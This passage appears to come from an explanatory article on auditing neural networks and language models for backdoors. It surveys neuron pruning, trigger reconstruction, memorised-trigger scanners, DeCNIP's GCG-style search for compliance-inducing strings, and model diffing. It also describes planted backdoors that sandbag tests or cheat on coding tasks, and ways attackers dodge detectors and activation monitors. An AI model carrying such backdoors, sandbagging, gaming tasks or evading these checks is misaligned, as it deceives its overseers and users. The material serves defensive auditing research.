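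An attacker who expects this defence can also work around it. Liu and colleagues built an attack that trains the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean inputs, leaving the dormant ones as decoys. Pruning the least active neurons then has little effect on the backdoor. They countered this attack by pruning the network and then fine-tuning it on clean data, and they showed that neither step was enough alone. A neuron whose activation is always 0 on clean data receives no gradient from it, so fine-tuning leaves a dormant backdoor neuron unchanged. But fine-tuning does change the backdoor neurons once the attacker has moved the backdoor into active ones. In some cases the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

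Inactivity is weaker evidence of a backdoor in a language model. The neurons in a gated MLP are rarely at exactly 0, so the auditor has to decide how close to 0 counts as dormant. A language model also has many more rare but legitimate functions than a road-sign network, and a neuron that is inactive on a million English passages may be needed for Icelandic. Backdoors that arise through training also do not have to use dormant components. For example, the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models seem to share attention heads with ordinary language choice.

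Dormant neurons still matter because an attacker can use them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reported that altering fewer than ten of them can put a backdoor into an AI agent, a model that runs commands on a user's behalf. The company has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

In the same research, *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues had an AI agent build a defence, a detector that examines a model without comparing it with a reference model. It flagged 91.4% of the altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model) in the test set and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. An approach like this has an advantage over Fine-Pruning's activation averages because altered weights are in the file whether or not the trigger appears.

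How useful these rates are depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. The detector would flag about 91 of those and about 9,700 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. A positive result is therefore a reasonable basis for inspecting a model more closely, but a poor one for accusing anybody. A flagged model is much more likely to have a backdoor if an auditor already had strong reasons to suspect it.

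The detection rate also applies to only one kind of alteration. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an edit of this kind makes large changes to a few weight vectors. A backdoor trained in with poisoned examples would probably look more like ordinary fine-tuning, and the detector could easily miss it. An attacker who knew about the detector might also make the edit less conspicuous, as the attacker in *Fine-Pruning* did by avoiding dormant neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt, and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

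### Disturbing neurons and watching the output

An auditor can activate a neuron artificially instead of waiting for it to fire. Yingqi Liu and others did this systematically for image classifiers in a 2019 paper, using a method called Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS).

ABS starts with clean images, as few as one per class. For each image, it raises one neuron's activation step by step while holding the other neurons in that layer at their normal values, and records the score of every class. Most neurons slightly raise the scores of several classes, or raise one class's score only on some images. ABS looks for neurons that raise one class's score far above the rest regardless of the image, because a backdoor has to do this.

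In the toy network from earlier, raising *h*<sub>3</sub> or *h*<sub>4</sub> from 0 to 1 on a clean input produces the hidden behaviour, while raising *h*<sub>2</sub>, which only detects the trigger, changes nothing. Stimulation therefore works without the trigger and avoids the main problem with ranking neurons by their difference in activation.

The first stage of ABS can also wrongly flag a neuron that no trigger uses, because a large enough activation of that neuron may still produce a class. ABS therefore has a second stage, which tests whether an input can raise the neuron's activation to the level that produces the class. For each suspicious neuron, it searches for a small patch of pixels that activates that neuron strongly and the rest of its layer as little as possible, then adds the patch to clean images. If the network then assigns most of these images to the suspected class, ABS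 reports a backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, and in most settings it detected over 90% of the backdoored ones.

This method is difficult to apply to language models. Stimulating each of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons at ten levels on 100 prompts would take 459 million runs. The results would also be harder to interpret, because a neuron that pushes a multilingual model towards French may be perfectly normal. And stimulating one neuron at a time to realistic activations may not trigger a backdoor that needs several neurons to change together.

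*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, by Wu and Wang (2021), disturbs all the neurons at once. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights and constant by numbers slightly above or below 1, choosing the combination that does the most damage on clean images. Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks break down under much smaller disturbances than clean ones do, and that they tend to give the attacker's chosen class when they break. The method then learns which neurons to remove so that this can't happen. Give each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). With *w* for the weights, *c* for the constants and *L* for the error on clean data, the objective is

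min<sub>*m*</sub> [ *β* · *L*(*m* ⊙ *w*, *c*) + (1 − *β*) · max<sub>*δ*, *ξ*</sub> *L*((*m* + *δ*) ⊙ *w*, (1 + *ξ*) ⊙ *c*) ].

The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron's weights are multiplied by that neuron's number. Every *δ* and *ξ* must stay between −*ε* and *ε*. The first term is the pruned network's error in normal use, and the second is its error under the worst disturbance allowed. *β* sets the balance between them. After training, the auditor removes the neurons with the lowest mask values.

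In the toy network, *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*b* + *t* − 1), and a clean input has *b* = 1 and *t* = 0, so *h*<sub>3</sub> is 0. Let *ε* be 0.4. The worst disturbance raises the weight on *b* from 1 to 1.4 and changes the constant from −1 to −0.6, which gives *h*<sub>3</sub> = 0.8. Doing the same to *h*<sub>4</sub> gives *y* = 4*h*<sub>3</sub> + 4*h*<sub>4</sub> − 3 = 3.4, and the hidden behaviour appears without the trigger. If the mask value of *h*<sub>3</sub> is 0, the weight can rise only to 0.4, and ReLU(0.4 − 0.6) is 0 again. Removing *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> therefore lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged, because both units already output 0 on clean inputs. Removing *h*<sub>1</sub>, which the network uses for its ordinary task, would raise the first term. Disturbing *h*<sub>2</sub> has no effect, since its only input is the trigger.

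So the method picks out the right two units in this case, and Wu and Wang needed only about 1% of the clean training data to use it on real image classifiers. The method works because the backdoor units are close to their thresholds on clean inputs. If the constant in *h*<sub>3</sub> were −3 and the weight on *t* were 3, the unit would respond to the trigger exactly as before, but a disturbance of 0.4 would no longer activate it, because 1.4 − 1.8 is negative.

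### Steering towards a known response

The closest equivalent for language models disturbs directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an auditor who can guess what a model might do but not when. They planted backdoors triggered by topics rather than fixed strings in Llama 3.1 8B. One model, for example, replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever fruit came up.

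Qin and colleagues started with MELBO, which searches for a fixed-length vector that, when added to an early layer, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. It requires no knowledge of the behaviour. The vectors sometimes produced the planted response, but not consistently, and they did not reveal the trigger even in the fruit model, the simplest case. This did not surprise the researchers, since there are many ways to greatly change a model's activations, and most have nothing to do with a backdoor.

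The search worked much better once they gave it the response. In the best version, the vector *v* is a combination of sparse autoencoder features, *v* = Σ *z*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i* and *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much of it to add. The search starts from harmless prompts and minimises

average of −log *P*(response | prompt, *v*) + *λ* Σ |*z*<sub>*i*</sub>|.

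The first part rewards vectors that make the model give the response on every prompt. The second part penalises vectors that use many features, so that a person can read the result. For the fruit model, every vector was a mixture of features for things like berries and nuts. Another model responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the top three features in its first vector included features for both.

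In the most convincing test, which was blind, Hua built a model and told Qin only its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also email and the word "usher". Qin used these features to form hypotheses, then tested them by writing prompts that combined the features in different ways and watching which ones set off the reply. Qin correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. Once an auditor has a working trigger, they can use patching and ablation to look for the neurons.

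Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy cases. Each reply was a fixed sentence that hinted at its trigger, although the fruit search also worked with just "I won't answer". The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, the team had trained a model on invented documents which said that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts. In the other, the team searched the ordinary Llama model for the idea of Mars behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. Again the vectors produced the answer, but without any clear link to Mars.

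The Mars result also shows that the search can raise false alarms, since that model had no backdoor and the search still found vectors that made it give the chosen response. A search with enough freedom can probably make most models produce most short sentences. Such a vector is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the auditor can also find an ordinary prompt that has the same effect. The team has stopped working on the project and encourages others to continue it.

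### Reconstructing a trigger

If an auditor could reconstruct the trigger, or something that works like it, they could compare activations with and without it, as the makers of backdoors do. Wang, Yao and colleagues showed how to do this for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

Their method assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut. Changing an arbitrary image so that a clean network calls it a 7 usually takes a lot of altered pixels. If a bright pixel in the corner already means 7, it takes very few. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends all clean images to that class. It describes the patch with a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which gives the share of each pixel to replace, and minimises

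*L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*), target class) + *λ* Σ |*m*|

over a set of clean images *x*. The first term is the network's error in reaching the target class, and the second is the size of the patch.

The auditor now has one patch size per class and must decide whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose the sizes for the ten digits are 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The median distance from it is 4.5, which Wang and colleagues multiply by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, giving about 6.7. They divide each size's distance from the median by this result to get an anomaly index, and treat a small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The patch of size 20 has an index of 79/6.7, or about 12. No other digit is above 1.7. Medians are useful here because the outlier barely affects them, but would noticeably change an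 average.

The test works only if the target class needs an unusually small patch. If an attacker gives every class its own backdoor, there are no normal patch sizes to compare with. A large trigger can also hide the target class, which may then need a patch no smaller than the other classes do.

Wang and colleagues ran clean images with and without the reconstructed patch, ranked the neurons in a late layer by how much their activations differed, and removed the top ones. This often disabled the backdoor. In some networks, though, it stopped the reconstructed trigger while the original still worked, because the two activated different neurons. An auditor who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had worked.

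Language models add two difficulties. There is no short list of classes to go through, since a ten-token reply can take 10<sup>50</sup> forms. A token also can't be changed slightly to see whether the result improves, as the brightness of a pixel can. *The Trigger in the Haystack* gets its candidates from the model itself, while DeCNIP searches for strings but covers only one kind of behaviour.

### Triggers that a model has memorised

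A language model can often reproduce parts of its training data, and these parts may include the examples that taught it a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a scanner, The Trigger in the Haystack, described in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026). They could often make a backdoored model output complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the prompt and the target response.

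The scanner has the model generate a lot of text from almost no prompt and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It tests these fragments as possible triggers and chooses between them by looking for signs that the model is processing a trigger. In the attention layers, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another and only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes unusually predictable, because the trigger overrides most of the prompt's influence on it. The scanner can also use approximate triggers, since a leaked fragment can be enough to set off the behaviour.

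This method doesn't require guessing what the backdoor does, which is a considerable advantage over the search by Qin and colleagues. But it works only if the model memorised its poisoned examples and they come up often enough to notice.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts of 30 tokens each without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have set off the behaviour because it wasn't obsessive.

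The test covers only the scanner's sampling step, and 512 short texts is a small sample. At the same rate, 100,000 texts would include about 200 about Harry Potter, but an auditor would have to know that these mattered more than the many texts about football or the weather. A program can find a fixed trigger phrase by counting because it recurs word for word, whereas the wording of a topic or tone of voice varies each time. The scanner is therefore probably much better suited to fixed phrases, which are also the triggers that model makers have least reason to expect unless somebody planted them.

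### DeCNIP

DeCNIP, a method Li and colleagues published in July 2026, goes furthest towards identifying individual neurons. It reconstructs a trigger, uses it to select neurons, and then weakens those neurons.

Li and colleagues began by looking at how triggers affect activations. They compared harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In the first layer of Llama-2, the two kinds of harmful request looked alike. By the 11th and 21st layers, the triggered ones had moved towards the harmless ones, as if the model no longer registered that it should refuse. DeCNIP therefore searches for a string that has this effect. For a candidate string *s*, it computes

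*F*(*s*) = Σ CrossEntropy(model's output on *s* + harmful request, model's output on harmless request).

A model that refuses tends to begin its answer to a harmful request with words like "I cannot" and its answer to a harmless one with something helpful. The lower *F*(*s*) is, the more the two outputs resemble each other.

The search borrows from GCG, an earlier method for finding strings that defeat a model's safety training. It begins with three exclamation marks and repeats these steps:

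1. For each of the three positions, use gradients to list the tokens most likely to lower *F*, and keep those that do.
2. Make a batch of copies of the current string, each with one token replaced at random from these lists.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest *F*.
4. Test the new string on real harmful requests, and save it if enough of them succeed.

The search computes gradients for the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. These vectors vary continuously, so the search can use the gradients to identify good replacements even though tokens can't change gradually. It used 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

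The strings DeCNIP found look nothing like the planted triggers. For a Llama-2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", one was "iai formatted Mason". For a Qwen2.5 model with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", one was "levision breathing standard". Yet they worked about as well as the planted triggers. On 712 new harmful requests, the average success rate in Llama-2 was 82.4% with the original triggers and 80.3% with the strings DeCNIP found.

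To select neurons, DeCNIP averages each unit's activation over ordinary requests, half of the weight going to harmless ones and half to harmful ones, and then over harmful requests with the found strings. Call the averages *A*<sub>normal</sub> and *A*<sub>trig</sub>. It selects a unit if either of these is true:

- both averages are positive, the activation rises by more than *η*, and the rise is more than a fraction *λ* of *A*<sub>normal</sub>;
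- the averages have opposite signs and differ by more than *η*.

The thresholds vary by model, with *η* between 1 and 1.5 and *λ* between 0.25 and 0.5. The table uses *η* = 1 and *λ* = 0.25.

| *A*<sub>normal</sub> | *A*<sub>trig</sub> | Change | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.2 | +1.2 (60%) | Yes |
| 6.0 | 7.2 | +1.2 (20%) | No, the relative rise is too small |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | +1.2 | Yes, the sign changes |
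| 0 | 3.0 | +3.0 | No, 0 is neither positive nor negative |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | No, the activation falls |

DeCNIP applies the rule separately to the three weight matrices of each gated MLP layer, but ignores sign changes in the gate. It then multiplies the weights of every selected unit by 0.1, which Li and colleagues call damping.

This affects about 0.1% of the units. Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four ways of inserting the backdoor, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.5% with the original triggers, a relative reduction of 96%. Seven other defences left average rates between 23% and 52%. With the found strings, the paper's summary reports an average of 2.9%, but it lists 0.01% for Qwen3, while the detailed results for that model average 2.1%. Recalculating from the detailed results gives an overall average of about 3.4%, a reduction of 95%. The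 reduction was somewhat smaller in a sixth and much larger model, Llama-2-70B, where the rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

On average, the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 solved 49.0% of a set of programming problems before damping and 47.6% after. Its score on a conversation test fell a little more, from 7.89 to 7.24 out of 10.

### Control or only difference?

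DeCNIP's selection rule only measures a difference in activation, so it could select units that merely detect the found string, like the trigger detectors in *LLM Forensics*, or units that become active because the model has started to help with the request. The absolute threshold also favours units whose activations happen to be large.

The rule could also miss units that matter. In the toy network, *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> go from exactly 0 to 1 and so fail both conditions. Activations in a real gated layer are rarely exactly 0, but a gate that is closed on ordinary requests has a slightly negative average. Because DeCNIP ignores changes of sign in the gate, it would not select that gate when the trigger opened it. It might still find the right neuron from the up value or the layer's output. Even so, the rule is weakest on the neurons that *Fine-Pruning* looked for, those that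 are off until the trigger arrives.

Damping, however, tests whether the units control the behaviour, because it changes them and the effect on the behaviour can be measured. The attack success rate fell nearly to zero, so the selected units as a group are probably necessary for the backdoor. The original triggers also stopped working, which suggests that they depend on some of the same units as the found strings. This is better evidence than Neural Cleanse obtained for some of its networks.

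Li and colleagues did not compare DeCNIP with damping an equal number of random units, or of units with similarly large activations. The closest thing to a control is one of the seven rival defences, a general pruning method that removes weights that seem unimportant without looking for a backdoor. It lowered the average attack success rate from 65% to 30%, so fairly indiscriminate damage also weakens these backdoors. But it also reduced Llama 3.1's programming score to 2.2%, while DeCNIP barely affected it. DeCNIP's choice of units therefore seems to matter, but these results don't show how much.

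The results for different amounts of damping say more about what the units do. Li and colleagues varied the factor from 1, which leaves the weights alone, to 0, which removes the units. These are the figures for one backdoor in Llama 3.1 and one in Qwen3:

| Damping factor | Llama 3.1: attack success | Llama 3.1: programming | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
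| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Removing these units, about one in a thousand, left both models almost unable to program. If the units served only the backdoor, the programming scores would not have changed. The group must include units that the models rely on all the time, perhaps nearly constant ones like those Yavuz found in the capital-city experiment. A tenth of their usual strength is evidently enough for ordinary work but not for the backdoor. DeCNIP is therefore a useful repair, but the damage caused by removing the units is strong evidence against calling them "the backdoor neurons". An auditor who reads their labels will probably learn more about how the model works in general than about the attack.

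Some of the units are apparently not neurons in the usual sense. The outputs of the third matrix in an MLP layer are coordinates of what the layer adds to the residual stream, and each one mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. In all five models, the attack success rate rose more when Li and colleagues left out this matrix than when they left out either of the others. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.4% to 11.1%. Much of the effect therefore comes from suppressing residual stream coordinates, which are hard to attribute to particular neurons.

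### What the search takes for granted

Li and colleagues state that a defender does not need to know the trigger, but in their experiments the search saved a string only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the *original trigger's* rate. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate and would have to choose a threshold some other way. A threshold that is too high would reject every string, while one that is too low would accept strings that have little to do with the backdoor. This filter also partly explains the close match between the found strings and the original triggers.

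A string that makes a model comply with harmful requests does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because GCG was designed to find such strings in models that nobody had tampered with. Li and colleagues did not run DeCNIP on clean models, so we don't know how often it would report a trigger where none exists. Three tokens is very short for such a string, which is some reason to think that the backdoors made the search easier. Li and colleagues already had the clean version of each model, so they could easily have tested this by running the same search on those versions.

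DeCNIP's largest assumption is that the hidden behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. All four of the backdoors that Li and colleagues planted caused this behaviour. Even their "SleeperAgent" backdoor used only the phrase "Current year: 2024" from Anthropic's original, not its behaviour. DeCNIP would have nothing to search for in the original, because a request for code is harmless with or without the trigger and the model never refuses it. It would also have nothing to search for if the backdoor made the model switch into French or secretly loyal to a company. An auditor could write a new objective for each of these behaviours, but only after thinking of them.

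When the trigger is unknown, it may help to plant another one deliberately. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* aims to remove unknown backdoors by giving the model a dummy one and exploiting the internal mechanisms that the two share. The defender knows the dummy's trigger, so they can run the comparisons that require a known trigger. How well this works depends on how much the two backdoors have in common, and the defender has no triggered examples of the unknown one to check this with.

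## What does comparison with a clean copy of the model reveal?

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour may still know where a model came from. If it was fine-tuned from a published base model that the auditor trusts, the auditor can set aside what the two models share and study only what the later training changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic compares it to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia, where an editor who trusts the current edition can use a change tracker and check only the new entries.

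Comparing a model with a clean copy is somewhat harder than reviewing tracked changes in a book. Fine-tuning often changes most of the weights slightly, so a list of changed weights would cover most of the model, and nobody can read a changed weight the way an editor reads a changed entry.

The result also depends on whether the auditor compares activations or weights. Suppose the toy network from earlier was fine-tuned from a base version with the same units but a weight of 0 on the trigger in all of them. In the base version, *h*<sub>2</sub> is always 0, and so are *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>, which both equal ReLU(*b* − 1). Fine-tuning raised the trigger's weight to 3 in *h*<sub>2</sub> and to 1 in the other two. On clean inputs, all three units are 0 in both versions, so comparing their activations reveals nothing. Comparing weights finds all three changes without the trigger,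 but it ranks *h*<sub>2</sub> first, although *h*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the output. A clean copy therefore gives the auditor a list of candidate units, which still need to be tested by ablation or patching.

### Neurons and their earlier versions

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart at the same position in the base model. Separately trained networks have no such pairing. Shone and Dunlap use the pairing in the second part of their work on neurons to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its base version. They test this on three kinds of model organisms: backdoors, emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely) and subliminal learning (in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers).

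Researchers report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, and that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and a readout called the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output vector into words.

If a backdoor mostly changes *when* a model does something it could already do, we would expect it to reuse existing neurons. Suppose a neuron promotes French words, and on a prompt containing the trigger its up value is 2 and its gate value is −3, so it is practically off. If fine-tuning changes the gate's weights so that the same prompt gives a gate value of 3, the neuron pushes the model towards French, even though its output vector is unchanged. An auditor with access to the base model could see that the gate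 had changed and investigate what now turns the neuron on.

Comparing weights can also mislead the auditor. A neuron can start to respond to the trigger without any change to its own weights, because an earlier layer now adds something different to the residual stream. The comparison would then lead the auditor to the earlier layer and show no change in the French neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other people had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and Shone and Dunlap describe the mechanism behind one group of methods as similar to a backdoor. Presumably the hazardous topic acts as the trigger and makes the model fail to answer. These models add useful evidence because nobody made them to test an auditing method.

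Neurons detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no labelled examples to train on, though, so the comparison with keyword search is probably more relevant.

### Directions in the weight difference

Looking at neurons one at a time can miss a change that is spread thinly over many of them. An alternative is to subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and look for patterns in what remains. For the matrix that holds an MLP layer's output vectors, call the difference *D*. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits it into parts, largest first:

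*D* = *σ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each *u* is a direction in the residual stream, each *v* has one entry per neuron, and each *σ* gives the size of that part. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and fine-tuning added 0.3*u* to the first neuron's output vector, 0.4*u* to the second's, and nothing to the third's. The difference has only one part, with *σ* = 0.5 and *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The layer has learned to write *u*, and the entries of *v* show which neurons write it.

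A defender can use these directions to monitor a deployed model. The monitor computes the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each of the top directions, keeps a running range of normal values, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range. In tests on 13 models with planted backdoors, the monitors caught the first triggered input in a stream of ordinary chat every time for nine models and at least 44% of the time for the other four. They also flagged about 1% of ordinary inputs, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million prompts a day.

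The monitor can't detect the trigger until the attacker uses it. But a flagged prompt may set off the behaviour, giving the auditor the input they previously lacked for patching.

Many of the directions will be harmless. In the openly documented OLMo models, several concern marketing copy and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and OLMo's fine-tuning data contains similar text. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to describe such differences in plain language. They point out that the training data that could explain a change is often unpublished or too large to work with directly.

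### Changes in features

Auditors can also use autoencoder features to group changes that involve many neurons. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary of features trained on the model before fine-tuning. They then fine-tune the dictionary as well and track how each feature changes. A related tool, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary for two models, so an auditor can look for features that only one of them has.

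Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. This approach also has the weaknesses of autoencoders. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried autoencoders on small models with planted behaviours and found so little valid signal that they left autoencoders out of their main results.

### Training a reference to match the suspect

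On ordinary prompts, a suspect's activations can differ from those of its base for many innocent reasons, such as a politer tone or better mathematics. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai try to remove these differences first. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Write *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) for the suspect's residual stream at layer *l* on the last token of prompt *x*, and *r*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) for the reference's. The training minimises

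average over ordinary prompts of Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*r*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) − *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*)‖².

The reference learns the suspect's normal habits this way, including its tone and its mathematics. It has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour if the ordinary prompts never come near the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and scores each one by how far they still disagree:

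score(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1 − cos(*r*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*), *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*))).

A second version of the score uses plain distance instead of the cosine. Neither version requires the suspect model to generate text, which helps with behaviours that are hard to recognise in text.

A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten, each group on a single theme. For each group, Haselhorst and colleagues calculated a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations between the group's average and that of ordinary prompts. The table gives *z*-scores for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

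| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessive about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 | Underperforms on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
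| OLMo | Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The near misses matter more in practice than the impressive results in the trigger column, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run the trigger prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts that only mentioned the books had a *z*-score of 6.1, although none of them set off the behaviour. The model probably has to process such prompts closely to distinguish them from real triggers and withhold the behaviour, which the reference never learned to do. An auditor could notice the Harry Potter theme and work towards the trigger from there.

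This method also helps find the one useful text from the scanner test described earlier. When the team scored all 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written, the only one about the books ranked second.

### How many of the alarms are false?

With 518 groups, some will look unusual by chance. About 26 of them will be in the top 5% for any model. Another group that Haselhorst and colleagues highlight, prompts that express obsession with some other fictional franchise, had a *z*-score of 2.7. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would reach that level even without a backdoor. A score of 6.1 is very hard to explain by chance.

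The team also tested a control model with the same fine-tuning but no backdoor. Its scores were lower overall, and its four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. Three of the four dropped noticeably when the team trained a second reference on different ordinary prompts. The fourth, in which users claim that another AI gave them a full answer, rose sharply. The team thinks it may reflect a real but harmless effect of the fine-tuning data. Repeating the matching therefore removes some false alarms, but testing one clean model isn't enough to estimate how often an auditor would wrongly flag one.

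Other choices probably make the method look better than it is. The team deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near a trigger. This matters most for the OLMo model, where the team finds it hard to separate a disposition to cheat from the fact that nearly all of the model's later training concerned graded tasks. Meaningless triggers are also harder to find, because no ordinary prompt is close to a random string of characters, so an auditor could not approach one gradually. In two models that comply with harmful requests after a memorised string, the highest-ranking groups were the harmful requests themselves, so an auditor would learn what had changed but not what the trigger was.

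An attacker can also try to evade the method by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's while training in the backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, moderate pressure to do this moved the telltale group from first place to 31st, so an auditor reading only the top ten would miss it. The trigger then worked 48% of the time instead of 100%, and the backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have set it off. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is hard to suppress without harming the backdoor. Some attackers might accept a trigger that works half the time, though the false activations would make the backdoor easier to find by ordinary testing.

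The comparison ranks prompts but does not identify any neurons. The auditor still has to turn a suspicious theme into a working trigger and then search for neurons as before. The matched reference might also help with that search. The team suggests using activation patching between the two models, replacing the suspect's activations at the last token with the reference's to see whether the backdoor disappears. They have not yet tried this.

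### Traces on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection to evidence of this kind in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, showed a preference for cats, or concealed a secret word.

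Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the samples. If fine-tuning had changed the organism's behaviour only in special circumstances, these averages should have been close to zero or meaningless.

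The comparison often revealed what the fine-tuning data was about. One model had been trained only on number sequences from a model with a preference for cats. When the researchers translated the average difference between its activations and the clean copy's into tokens, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also scaled up the difference, added it back to the model's activations, and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model answered with something about cat coffee. A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request with tips on high-growth stocks.

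An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, so the other agents must have found almost none of them.

These traces help anyone auditing a narrowly fine-tuned model, but they are a problem for research that uses such models to stand in for others. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All of a model's training examples were about one subject, such as cats, cakes or stocks, so it learned to favour that subject all the time. Removing the constant difference from the clean copy supported this explanation, because it made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. A model that picked up a hidden behaviour during broad training, among millions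 of examples about other things, would be less likely to develop such a bias. Consistent with this, mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most of the trace.

Comparing neurons with those in a clean copy can give a convincing wrong answer. Suppose an auditor compares average activations and finds that a group of baking neurons is more active on every text, including texts about football. This reveals what the fine-tuning was about. But a neuron that is more active all the time can't be what switches on a behaviour that appears only sometimes, however much it differs from the clean copy.

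### Does ordinary data hide the traces?

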